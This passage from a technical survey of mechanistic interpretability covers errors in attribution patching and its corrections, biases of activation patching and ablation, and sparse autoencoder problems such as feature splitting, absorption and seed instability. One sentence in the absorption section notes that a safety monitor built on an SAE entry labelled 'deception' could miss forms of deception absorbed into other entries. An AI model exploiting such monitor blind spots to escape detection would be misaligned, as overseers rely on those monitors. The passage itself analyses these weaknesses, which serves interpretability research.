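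In *When Attribution Patching Lies*, Zhang and Wang (2026) measured these errors in five model families, from GPT-2 (124 million parameters) to Gemma 2 (9 billion). Their main sweep compared estimates with exact patches for several kinds of component. The table gives the median error as a percentage of the true effect, with a range where they tested several models.

| Component patched | Linear estimate | With second-order term |
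|---|---|---|
| Attention head outputs | 4.1–7.4 | 0.5–1.3 |
| MLP neurons, after their nonlinear function | 4.3–6.2 | 4.0–6.1 |
| MLP neurons, before their nonlinear function | 32.8–35.4 | 11.7–15.6 |
| Residual stream | 42.1–45.4 | 13.6–14.2 |
| Whole MLP output (one model) | 45.6 | 15.7 |

Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to the rest of the network rather than to the patched component's own nonlinear function. They found that curvature measured through the whole network was 2 to 66 times the neuron's own curvature and almost uncorrelated with it. Correcting the estimates with the neuron's own curvature produced errors above 750 per cent. This correction is a weaker test than it looks, because its formula, ½f″(z)δ², leaves out how strongly the neuron's output affects the final score. Their measurements also suggest that, for neurons, the nonlinear function contributes a good deal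 to the error. In the two Pythia models, the median error was about 35 per cent when they patched before the function and 4 to 6 per cent when they patched after it.

The problem is worse than the medians suggest for the components that researchers care about most. In one standard test, the model should complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", and researchers patch in activations from a prompt with the names swapped. In GPT-2, head 11 of layer 4, which detects repeated tokens, has the seventh-largest true effect of the 144 heads. Attribution patching underestimated its effect by a factor of 4.4 and ranked it 27th. Adding the second-order term moved it up to 12th. According to Zhang and Wang, attribution patching tends to underestimate the effects of heads with large activations, for which the swap also produces a large δ.

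### Screen, flag and fix

Zhang and Wang turn the expansion into a warning for unreliable estimates. Their reliability score compares the omitted second-order term with the estimate itself:

R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

A small R means the linear estimate is probably sound. When R is near 1, the omitted term is about as large as the estimate and could cancel it. For the misranked head in GPT-2, R was 1.32.

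The score does not require the full Hessian, which would be enormous. Software can compute the product Hδ by differentiating the gradient once more, so the whole calculation takes two backward passes. The proposed procedure has three steps:

1. Screen every component with attribution patching.
2. Flag those whose R exceeds a threshold, typically between 0.1 and 0.3.
3. Fix the flagged estimates by adding ½δᵀHδ, in several steps if δ is large.

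Zhang and Wang report that flagging components with a threshold of 0.1 on the names task in GPT-2 gives 97 per cent of the benefit of correcting everything, with 28 per cent of the computation. But R contains the same term that the one-step fix adds, so anyone who has computed R for a component can correct it with no extra computation. Flagging saves computation only with a more demanding fix, such as a multi-step correction or an exact patch.

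R flags most bad estimates, along with many good ones. On Pythia-410M, a threshold of 0.3 flagged 89 per cent of the estimates that were wrong by more than half, but only 36 per cent of the flagged estimates were that bad. The same threshold flagged 40 per cent of components in that test and 7 per cent in another on the same model, so users can't assume that it will produce a short list.

The next table shows how well the corrections worked on three tasks: the names task, completing a fact, and completing "The war lasted from the year 17XX to the year 17" with a later year. Each figure is the average error on the five components with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects.

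| Model and task | Linear estimate | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients, ten points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | too slow |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | too slow |

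On Pythia-410M, the one-step correction overshot, as it does for the large patch on the example curve. Integrated gradients here follow one head at a time from its old activation to its new one. Doing this on an 8-billion-parameter model would take about 25 GPU-days per task.

The factual results are harder to explain. With enough points, following a single head along its path should recover the exact patching effect, yet about 40 per cent error remained on Gemma-2-2B. On Pythia's names task, the error was slightly higher with 35 points than with ten. Curvature along the path therefore does not seem to explain the whole gap between the estimates and the exact patches, and a better Taylor expansion may not close it.

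Even so, the uncorrected method usually finds most of the important heads. On the names task in GPT-2, it recovered 95 per cent of the true top 20, and the second-order correction recovered all of them. On the years task, it found an average of 70 per cent of the true top five, compared with 83 per cent for the five-step correction. Claims about the broad set of important heads are therefore safer than claims about a particular head near the cut-off.

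### Learning the error from exact patches

Researchers can also measure the bias directly by comparing estimates with exact patches. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (Zhang, Zheng and Wang, 2026) did this in GPT-2 and found that four components accounted for 80 per cent of the total error. The same components had similar errors on new prompts. In two larger models, the errors in average effects over 100 prompts mostly had the same sign across attention heads. Averaging over more prompts would therefore leave most of this error, but a researcher can estimate it from a sample and subtract it.

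For a single prompt, their method runs exact patches on 256 neurons in a layer: 64 chosen from across the whole range of estimated effects, and the 192 others with the largest estimates. It then shifts every unmeasured estimate by the median error of the 64. On Gemma-2-9B, which has 14,336 neurons per layer, this cut the average error by 17 to 26 per cent compared with using the same computing time to check only the largest estimates.

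The choice of sample matters. When Zhang and colleagues took the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates instead, the shift increased the average error in eight of nine settings, because those neurons were not typical of the rest.

The new method reduces an error that was already small. On the prompts used to compare methods, uncorrected attribution patching had a total error of 1.4 to 1.8 per cent of the total effect, and the new method lowered this to between 0.7 and 1.2 per cent. It also did better than second-order correction or integrated gradients applied to 256 neurons, and took much less time.

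Corrections learned on earlier prompts were less dependable. They cut the error in average effects by 75 to 79 per cent for factual completion, without any exact patches on the new prompts, but raised it by 52 per cent for the names task in Qwen2.5-7B. Zhang and colleagues suspect selection bias there too, because the calibration had concentrated on heads with large estimated effects.

### Relevance patching

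Relevance patching, or RelP, keeps the attribution patching formula but changes the backward pass that supplies the slope. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) takes the rules for the new backward pass from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a network's output among its inputs, layer by layer.

GELU, the nonlinear function in GPT-2's neurons, multiplies its input z by a factor Φ(z) between 0 and 1. Its true slope accounts for changes in both z and Φ(z). RelP's rule for GELU treats Φ(z) as a constant, so the coefficient becomes Φ(z), which is the output divided by the input. Dividing the output by the input on the saturated curve would replace the slope of 0.034 at x = 1 with f(1)/1 = 0.993. This coefficient gives the exact effect of a patch from 1 to 0 but only approximates the effect of other patches.

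Other rules hold a different part of the computation constant:

- In normalisation layers, which rescale the residual stream, the scaling factor stays fixed.
- In attention heads, the attention weights stay fixed.
- Where two signals multiply each other, each gets half the credit, because the ordinary gradient would count their product twice.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compared RelP and attribution patching with exact patching on 100 prompt pairs for the names task, in eight models. The two methods differed most on MLP outputs and the residual stream. For MLP outputs in GPT-2 Large, the correlation with exact patching was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP. Both methods need two forward passes and one backward pass.

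A high correlation does not guarantee accurate sizes, since halving every estimate would not change it. The attention rule also treats attention weights as fixed, so a component's score omits any effect it has by changing where a later head attends. Sundararajan and colleagues objected more generally that layer-wise relevance propagation can produce different scores for two networks with identical outputs for every input. This is a serious fault in a method for explaining inputs. It matters less for internal components, because their effects can differ between such networks and a researcher can check those effects with an exact patch.

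### What the impossibility result rules out

Completeness fixes the saturation problem, but a score that satisfies it does not always show whether a small increase in the input would raise or lower the output. Suppose two models each have one input, and both output 0 at the baseline and 0.5 at the input being explained. Completeness requires a score of 0.5 for both, even if a small increase from that input would raise one model's output and lower the other's.

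Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove a general version. It covers every method that is both complete and linear, where linear means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, each input's score depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients qualify, and so does SHAP, a popular method that averages an input's contribution over combinations of the other inputs. The theorem makes two main assumptions:

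- The input can vary continuously around its present value, and the baseline has some weight outside the neighbourhood of interest.
- The set of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour inside that neighbourhood with simple piecewise linear behaviour outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.

Now let someone use the score to decide between two local behaviours, such as rising and falling. Sensitivity is the guaranteed chance of recognising one and specificity the guaranteed chance of recognising the other, over all models in the set. The theorem states that

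specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

which is no better than tossing a coin. The proof keeps the model's behaviour near the input fixed and bends the function further away until the score takes any desired value. A positive score therefore does not imply that raising the input would raise the output, and a score of zero does not imply that the output ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that drew the latter conclusion about eligibility criteria with scores near zero.

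The guarantee is for the worst case, and the methods might work better on trained networks. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained networks on five tabular and three image datasets, then tested how well attributions predicted whether increasing a feature would improve the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and two other local methods sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did well on individual pixels.

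Several uses of gradient attribution remain valid despite the theorem. Plain gradients detect sensitivity to a small enough change, and for a linear model all these methods give the right answer. Integrated gradients account for the total difference in the model's output between an input and its baseline. The theorem also doesn't apply to attribution patching, which doesn't satisfy completeness and is designed to predict the effect of one specified change.

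The theorem concerns only complete and linear methods and one kind of question, so Sarpong and Commey describe it too broadly when they say that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. For that kind of question, Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the input many times and recording the output. They calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect sensitivity to any of ten features more than 90 per cent of the time with no false alarms, provided the output cannot change too abruptly.

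### What attribution cannot register

An attribution score applies to one output on one prompt, relative to one baseline or contrasting prompt. Averaging over prompts summarises those cases but does not extend the score to other behaviours. A component that affects the choice between "Mary" and "John" may also affect the tone of the whole reply, but a score computed from the two names does not measure the effect on tone.

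Most scores also treat components one at a time. If two heads supply the same information, patching either one alone may change the output little, while patching both changes it a lot. Zhang and Wang's correction omits these joint effects because the number of pairs to measure grows with the square of the number of components. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that integrated gradients do not address how inputs interact or what logic the network applies to them.

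A score also doesn't show what a component represents. Attribution can show that head 11 of layer 4 matters for the names task, but researchers had to look at which words the head attends to to learn that it detects repeated tokens. The nodes of an attribution graph do have descriptions, but these come from the transcoder's dictionary, not from the gradients.

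## Biases of patching and ablation

Researchers often check probes, gradient estimates and dictionary features against the result of an activation patch or an ablation, which they treat as the correct answer. This result shows exactly what the network outputs after the edit. But researchers usually want to know what a component does in the unedited network, and the edit can mislead them about that.

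### Restoring and corrupting

Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe the standard procedure as three runs:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, such as "The Colosseum is in", and record the output.
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

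If the third run gives "Paris", the component matters for the answer. Researchers often measure this with the logit difference, LD = logit(Paris) − logit(Rome), and scale it so that 0 means no effect and 1 means full recovery:

(LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

The patch can also go the other way, with a corrupted activation inserted into a clean run. Let x be the clean prompt, x′ the corrupted one and M(x) the component's activation on x. Y(x) is the output measure, and Y(x, m) is its value when the component is held at m. The two effects are:

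restoring: Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

corrupting: Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))

Researchers call these denoising and noising. They look like two ways of measuring the same thing, but Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that they differ by an interaction term:

corrupting − restoring = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′)) − Y(x′, M(x)) + Y(x′)

The interaction is zero when the component's contribution simply adds to those of the other components. Otherwise, the component's effect depends on what the rest of the network is doing.

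### Redundant, joint and additive components

Suppose components A and B are both 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. The table shows how much each patch changes the output under three arrangements.

| Output | Corrupt A | Corrupt both | Restore A | Interaction for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A or B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| A and B | 1 | 1 | 0 | +1 |
| A + B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

If the output is "A or B", corrupting A alone changes nothing because B is still on. The same is true of B, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters. Restoring A in a run where both are corrupted reveals its effect. If the output is "A and B", restoring A alone does nothing because B is still off, but corrupting A in a clean run reveals its effect.

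Both errors occur in GPT-2 on the names task, where the right answer is "Mary" and the wrong one is "John". A few attention heads, known as name movers, copy the right name to the output. Vaidyanathan and colleagues corrupted the prompt by using three unrelated names. Restoring head 9 of layer 9, a name mover, raised the logit difference by 2.575, the largest effect of any head. Corrupting it lowered the difference by only 0.294, the 12th largest effect. Nine heads that help to detect the repeated name showed the opposite pattern. All nine ranked in the top 26 when corrupted, but only one did when restored, because their information is of little use unless other heads act on it.

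Across all heads, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.509 on this task in GPT-2 small and 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. They agreed much better (0.919) when the corrupted prompt only swapped the names. A formula explains why:

interaction = δ_Mᵀ H̄ δ_B

Here δ_M is the change in the component's output between the two prompts, δ_B is the change in everything that bypasses the component, and H̄ is the average curvature of the later computation. Similar prompts make both δ_M and δ_B small, but they also hide some components. With swapped names, the corrupting ranking would leave four heads of the known circuit out of the top 26, including one that ranks second with unrelated names.

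In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) run a circuit search in both directions and use the disagreement to sort the circuit's connections. Connections found only by corrupting count as parts of AND gates, those found only by restoring count as parts of OR gates, and those found by both count as additive. On the names task, the OR gates almost always joined components with the same function, and the AND gates usually joined components with different functions.

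Redundancy also makes circuits vary from run to run. If two routes feed an OR gate, a search that deletes connections one at a time will drop the first route it tests, because the output doesn't change, and then keep the other. Which route appears in the circuit therefore depends on the order of the search. Chen and colleagues found that searching in both directions made circuits from different random seeds more alike. Sorting connections into gate types works only if the two searches return circuits of about the same size, and the gate labels simplify how real networks behave. For example, Vaidyanathan and colleagues found two groups of heads that both had positive interactions with the rest of the network, but whose interactions with a third group of heads had opposite signs.

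### Compensation after an ablation

Redundancy can also involve later layers changing their output in response to an ablation. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) studied this in a 7-billion-parameter language model completing 1,209 factual prompts. It compared two measures of each layer's importance. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the top token. The total effect is how far that logit falls when the layer is ablated and later layers are free to respond.

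McGrath and colleagues found that, for most layers and prompts, the total effect of ablating a layer was smaller than the layer's direct contribution to the top token's logit. One would expect it to be at least as large, since an ablation should also disrupt later layers that rely on the missing output. But when they ablated an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the top token, and some late MLPs that normally lower that token's logit lowered it less. In the middle layers, these responses together restored about 70 per cent of the lost logit, so an ablation there would show only about a third of the layer's direct contribution. The model was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training and that earlier researchers had suspected was the cause.

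*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports that removing GPT-2's three main name-mover heads lowers the logit difference on the names task by only 0.28, from 2.57. Earlier work had identified eight backup heads that compensate for the loss. Removing the backups as well does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

Gong and colleagues searched for backup heads by measuring each head's ablation effect twice, with the main heads present and with them removed, and ranking heads by the increase. This ranking distinguished the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed on the intact model. When they instead removed other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUROC fell to about 0.40, so the increase depends on which heads are missing. Researchers must already know the main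 heads to use this method. The eight labels also came from a similar knockout experiment, which explains some of the ranking's agreement with them.

Whether the backups really "switch on" is disputed. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that these components oppose the main signal all the time, and that an ablation only removes what they were opposing. They tested this in four models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the verdict. Instead of deleting this signal, they varied its strength, λ, from +1 (normal) through 0 (no difference between true and false) to −1 (reversed), and measured each later component's contribution E:

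E(λ) = own + γλ

Ahmad and colleagues found that the contributions of later components followed roughly straight lines, whereas a component that switched on after an ablation would stay flat and then rise. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes opposed the main signal. Lines fitted at three strengths also predicted the contributions at two intermediate strengths fairly well.

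So a component with no visible effect in the intact model isn't necessarily dormant. If own is 0.3 and γ is −0.3, the component contributes 0 at normal strength and 0.3 once the signal is gone, without any switch. Most of Ahmad and colleagues' evidence comes from one-word verdicts, though seven of the ten heads they could test on the names task behaved the same way. They accept that real switches may exist elsewhere. With or without a switch, an ablation understates what the ablated component normally contributes.

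### Replacement values and unfamiliar states

Setting an activation to zero may not remove its information, as the same scale shows. Suppose a neuron has the value 6 on a true statement and 4 on the matching false one, so the neutral value is the midpoint, 5. Zero is five times as far from neutral as either normal value. It is on the opposite side of neutral from the true statement's value, so λ is −5 for that statement, and on the same side as the false statement's value, so λ is +5 for that one. The ablation therefore gives the later layers an exaggerated "false" signal in both cases. Replacing the activation with an average brings it closer to neutral, but the average can still be far from the midpoint of a particular pair.

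An extreme value can also put the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Zhang and Nanda found signs of this with a popular corruption method that adds random noise to the vectors of key tokens. On clean prompts in the names task, the name movers gave 58 per cent of their attention to the right name. Swapping the names preserved this pattern with the roles reversed, but noise split the attention almost evenly between the two names, at 26 and 21 per cent. Restoring the heads that steer the name movers recovered the full logit difference after a swap but only about half after noise, which suggests that the noise had disrupted more than the information under study.

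The choice of corruption can change a study's main conclusion. An influential experiment that used noise had located factual recall in GPT-2 XL's early-middle MLP layers. When Zhang and Nanda repeated it with swapped subjects instead, the peak in patching effect at those layers largely disappeared. Noise gave peaks two to five times as high as swaps did, although swaps gave the sharper result on some arithmetic tasks in another model. Zhang and Nanda recommend swaps where possible. Swaps keep each activation realistic, but a patched run still combines one prompt's activation with another prompt's context, and the network may never produce that combination by itself.

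### Metrics and the definition of the task

The choice of output measure can also hide components. Some heads in GPT-2 lower the logit of the correct name. In Zhang and Nanda's swapped prompts, the probability of that name was already 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than 0.03. One of these harmful heads lowered it by 0.022, just short of their detection threshold. With three unrelated names, the starting probability was 0.0005, and the probability measure missed both harmful heads. The logit difference detected both because it has no lower bound.

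*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists six choices in designing an ablation, including the replacement value, the token positions, and whether to cut whole components or single connections. The seven earlier studies it compares each made a different combination. The original study of the names circuit replaced everything outside the circuit with average activations and recovered 87 per cent of the model's logit difference. Other reasonable choices gave scores above 100 per cent or below 0 for the same circuit. Cutting connections instead of components raised the score, while ablating at every token position lowered it. Averaging the percentages for each prompt also gave much higher scores than calculating one percentage from the averages.

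These differences arise partly because the methods test different things. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny transformer compiled from a known program, which computes the proportion of earlier characters that are "x". One connection carries only token positions, which are the same for every input. Swapping in activations from another input therefore leaves the positions intact, and the connection looks unnecessary. Zeroing the activations destroys the positions, so the connection looks essential. An earlier benchmark had graded swap-based searches against the circuit needed under zeroing, which lowered their scores. When Miller and colleagues graded them against the circuit needed under swaps, all three search methods scored perfectly.

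In the names circuit, replacing activations with values from other prompts or with averages preserves whatever is constant across the prompts, including the model's recognition that a name should come next. A researcher who wants to include that mechanism in the circuit has to set activations to zero instead, even though this tends to create states the model doesn't normally reach.

### Activating a dormant pathway

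Since a component often carries several kinds of information, researchers also patch single directions within its activation. If v is a direction of length 1 and h_A and h_B are the activations on prompts A and B, patching from A into B gives

h_patched = h_B + (v·h_A − v·h_B) v

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that a patch along the direction v can succeed even if the model does not store the relevant information along v. The direction can combine a part that varies with the information but has no effect on the output (disconnected) with a part that could affect the output but normally doesn't vary (dormant). Patching along v then uses the difference in the disconnected part to change the dormant part, which changes the output.

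The network in their small example copies a number x to its output. It has three hidden units with values (x, 0, x), and its output is 0 times the first unit, plus 2 times the second, plus 1 times the third, so only the third unit carries x to the output. Patching from x = 5 into x = 1 along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, which excludes the third unit, changes the hidden values from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. The patch has the desired effect, but it works through the second unit, which is zero on every ordinary input.

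Makelov and colleagues report the same illusion in GPT-2 on the names task. A direction in an MLP layer seemed to encode the position of a name, although earlier work had found that the layer contributed almost nothing. They argue that the illusion is likely in any MLP layer between two components that communicate through the residual stream. It would also explain why researchers can edit a fact by changing weights that don't appear to store it. They test for the illusion by removing the disconnected part of the direction and checking whether the patch still works.

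Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this test rejects good directions. In the small example, both sides accept the third unit, (0, 0, 1), as the correct direction. Patching along it gives 5. Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with that gives 1.8, only 20 per cent of the effect. The illusory direction keeps 40 per cent under the same calculation, which seems to strengthen the objection. Makelov and colleagues' code also rescales the remaining part to length 1. In this example, rescaling restores the full effect for both directions, so that version of the test does not distinguish them either.

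Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Patches in the MLP layers changed the answer as predicted in at most 4.2 per cent of cases, while GPT-2 answers 91.6 per cent of the unedited prompts correctly. Makelov and colleagues had relied on shifts in the logit difference, which can be large without changing the answer.

Wu and colleagues are right about the test, but their reply doesn't justify the inference that Makelov and colleagues criticise. Wu and colleagues prefer to call such cases discoveries about distributed representations, which is reasonable if the aim is to find edits that control the output. But a successful patch is not enough to show that the model uses a direction on ordinary inputs. Checking whether the patched state is unfamiliar is not enough either, because the correct patch produces (1, 0, 5), which also never occurs naturally. In the small example,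 a researcher could hold the second unit at its usual value of 0 during the patch, so that the illusory patch would fail and the correct one would still work. In a large network, nobody has a list of dormant directions to hold fixed. Makelov and colleagues recommend further experiments on how the rest of the circuit writes and reads the direction, and they did this successfully for a direction in GPT-2's residual stream.

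### Incompatible circuits and flexible alignments

Even a well-designed patch may leave several explanations possible. In an extreme case, Méloux and colleagues found 85 perfect circuits for XOR in one small network. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* attributes much of this problem in causal methods to redundant pathways. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory accounts of the same mechanism. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their methods differed too much for their results to be compared directly.

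Causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a particular algorithm, has a related problem. A researcher matches each variable in the algorithm to part of the network's activations, swaps that part between prompts, and checks whether the output changes as it would under the algorithm. Wu and colleagues' method learns which directions to match with each variable, so it considers only linear matches.

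Lan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Sutter and colleagues (2025) suggesting that such tests become uninformative when the matching is too permissive. In an extreme case, the activations still identify the whole prompt, and the matching can be any function. The matching can then compute the algorithm's variable from the prompt, even if the network never computes that variable. It can also simulate a change in the variable by replacing the activations with those from a prompt that has the required answer. Almost any algorithm that gives the right answers would pass, because the matching performs the computation that the researcher attributes to the network.

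Restricting the matching to straight directions makes the test harder to pass, but the test may then reject the correct algorithm if the network stores a variable along a curve.

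## Biases of sparse dictionaries

Researchers must decide which part of the activations to test before running a patch, and many now choose from the dictionaries of sparse autoencoders (SAEs). SAE training rewards accurate reconstruction from few active entries, and several of the method's biases follow from that reward alone.

### The objective and its variants

Written out, an SAE's encoder and decoder are:

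z = σ(W_enc a + b_enc)

â = b_dec + z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + z_m d_m

Here a is the model's activation, â is the reconstruction, dⱼ is the direction of entry j (usually of length 1) and zⱼ is how active that entry is. The function σ sets negative values to zero. The original version, known as ReLU with an L1 penalty, minimises the usual sum of reconstruction error and sparsity penalty, averaged over tokens:

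‖a − â‖² + λ(z₁ + z₂ + … + z_m)

Later architectures limit the number of active entries in other ways:

- *TopK* keeps the k largest values of z on each token and sets the rest to zero.
- *BatchTopK* keeps an average of k per token across a batch, so some tokens get more than others.
- *JumpReLU* learns a threshold for each entry and penalises the number of entries above it.
- *Matryoshka* SAEs train nested dictionaries, so the first few entries must give a reasonable reconstruction by themselves.

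A short calculation shows which features the L1 version favours. Suppose a feature appears on a share p of tokens with strength c, and its direction is at right angles to everything else. Leaving it out of the dictionary costs pc² in squared error. Including it costs p[(c − z)² + λz], which is smallest at z = c − λ/2. The saving is therefore

p(c − λ/2)²

With an L1 penalty of weight λ, representing a feature in a sparse dictionary reduces the training loss in proportion to the feature's frequency and roughly to the square of its strength. Representing a feature weaker than λ/2 doesn't reduce the loss, and the dictionary underestimates the strength of all other features by λ/2. TopK removes this underestimate but still drops a weak feature whenever k stronger ones are active.

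If the sparsity penalty λ is small, representing a feature of strength 1 that appears on one token in 100 lowers the average loss by about 0.01. Representing a feature three times as strong that appears on one token in 100,000 lowers it by 0.00009, about a hundredth as much. A dictionary of limited size therefore tends to leave out rare concepts, even ones that the model represents strongly. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes attempts to counter this by sampling more text about rare concepts or changing the training objective to emphasise them.

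### Splitting and composition

A larger dictionary often divides one concept among several entries, an effect called feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption* (2024), Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues looked for features that track the first letter of a word in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model. One dictionary had two entries for L, one for lowercase and one for uppercase. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) gives the example of a punctuation feature that splits into separate features for commas, full stops and question marks, with none left for punctuation in general.

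The training objective does not discourage feature splitting. In the simple model of splitting in *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026), several entries share the parent's direction and each is active on a different part of its inputs. Together they contribute exactly what the parent did, so the reconstruction and the L1 penalty are unchanged. If the new entries can also shift slightly towards the directions for commas or full stops, the reconstruction improves and the objective favours splitting.

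Chanin and colleagues do not consider splitting a serious problem, because the pieces are usually easy to find. They train a probe on the k most useful entries and count a split when adding one more entry clearly improves the probe. However, a researcher who finds only one piece may mistake it for the whole concept.

Dictionaries can also merge concepts. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the example of a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A six-entry dictionary describes a blue square with two entries, "blue" and "square". A nine-entry dictionary can have an entry for each combination and needs only "blue square". If both features have strength 1 and their directions are at right angles, the L1 penalty falls from 2λ to 1.41λ. The larger dictionary scores better even if the network handles colour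 and shape separately.

### Absorption

Absorption occurs when a general feature does not activate because a more specific one is active. For example, a model may represent both "starts with S" and "short" when it processes the word "short". The table compares two dictionaries that reconstruct the activations perfectly, assuming that both features have strength 1 and point at right angles to each other.

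| Word | Separate entries | "Short" entry absorbs "starts with S" |
|---|---|---|
| sun | "starts with S" = 1; total 1 | "starts with S" = 1; total 1 |
| short | "starts with S" = 1, "short" = 1; total 2 | "short" = 1.41; total 1.41 |

In the second dictionary, the direction of the "short" entry is a mixture of both features. Training favours this dictionary because it has the lower L1 penalty and needs only one active entry for "short". The "starts with S" entry still looks right on most words, but it does not activate on "short".

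Chanin and colleagues confirmed this with four artificial features and a dictionary of four entries. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all of them. When a specific feature occurred only alongside a general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one but still recovered the two unrelated features.

Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One entry in layer 3 fired on most words starting with S but not on "short", where an entry for that word fired instead. The "short" entry's direction was only slightly aligned with a probe for S, but the entry was about five times as active as the S entry normally was, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction. Ablating the "short" entry strongly reduced the model's ability to name the first letter, but had little effect after they removed the S component from the entry's direction.

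They then measured how often absorption occurs, counting a word when a probe recognised its first letter, none of the main entries for that letter fired, and a single other entry aligned with the probe had by far the largest effect when ablated. Absorption occurred in every dictionary they tested. According to *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), average rates reached about 0.35 and rose with dictionary size and sparsity. This count misses cases where several entries share the absorbed feature or the main entry fires weakly. It also relies on a probe to define the correct feature, but a dictionary can disagree with the probe and still describe the model correctly.

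Because of absorption, a safety monitor that relies on an entry labelled "deception" could miss the kinds of deception that have their own entries. Examples on which the entry fires would not reveal this gap. *C²R* (2026) proposes to remedy both splitting and absorption with a training penalty for spreading one feature over several entries.

### Changes with size, seed and data

Leask and colleagues tested whether a large enough dictionary would give one complete list of basic features. They took entries from a larger dictionary and added them to a smaller one trained on the same GPT-2 activations. Entries that closely resembled an existing one usually made the reconstruction worse, because the reconstruction then included the same information twice. Entries with no close match usually improved it, so the smaller dictionary had missed some information. For example, a dictionary of 1,536 entries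 had one for the phrase "make sure" that had no close match in a dictionary of 768.

A second SAE can be trained on the directions in a first SAE's dictionary to see whether its entries break down further. When this was done with a 49,152-entry dictionary, an entry for Albert Einstein decomposed into parts that included scientists, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of an entry's parts, a language model picked the right entry from five options 73 per cent of the time. This is evidence that many entries are not basic units, but the parts may not be basic units either, because the second SAE has the same biases as the first and explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the directions.

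The features a dictionary learns also depend on its random starting values. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained dictionaries of about 131,000 entries on Llama 3 8B, changing only the random seed, and found that the runs shared just 30 per cent of their features. ReLU dictionaries with an L1 penalty were more consistent across seeds than TopK ones.

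Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK dictionaries of 16,384 entries on one layer of GPT-2. They counted a feature as reappearing in another dictionary if its cosine similarity to some direction there was at least 0.7 (1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle). On average, a feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other dictionaries. Paulo and Belrose used a different model and dictionary size, so neither figure is a general rate.

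Most features in this experiment either reappeared nearly every time or almost never. The unstable ones were active less than half as often as the stable ones and tended to respond to word fragments, capital letters or punctuation. Removing them did little damage to the reconstruction or to GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many unstable features as stable ones.

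However, the unstable features together covered much the same region of activation space in every run, so they were not pure noise. Each run divided that region along different directions. A claim about the region may therefore hold across seeds even if a claim about one of its features does not. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new dictionaries from the features that reappeared most often. After brief further training, these dictionaries explained nearly as much variance as ordinary ones.

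The choice of training text also affects stability. Gerasimov and colleagues cite Cho and colleagues (2025), who found that dictionaries agreed better across seeds when trained on text from the model itself. External text can contain material that is unusual for the model.

### Recovering known features

Researchers have no list of true features to check a dictionary against, so they usually judge it by its explained variance, which is 1 minus the ratio of the reconstruction error to the variance of the activations. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested this measure on artificial data whose true features they knew.

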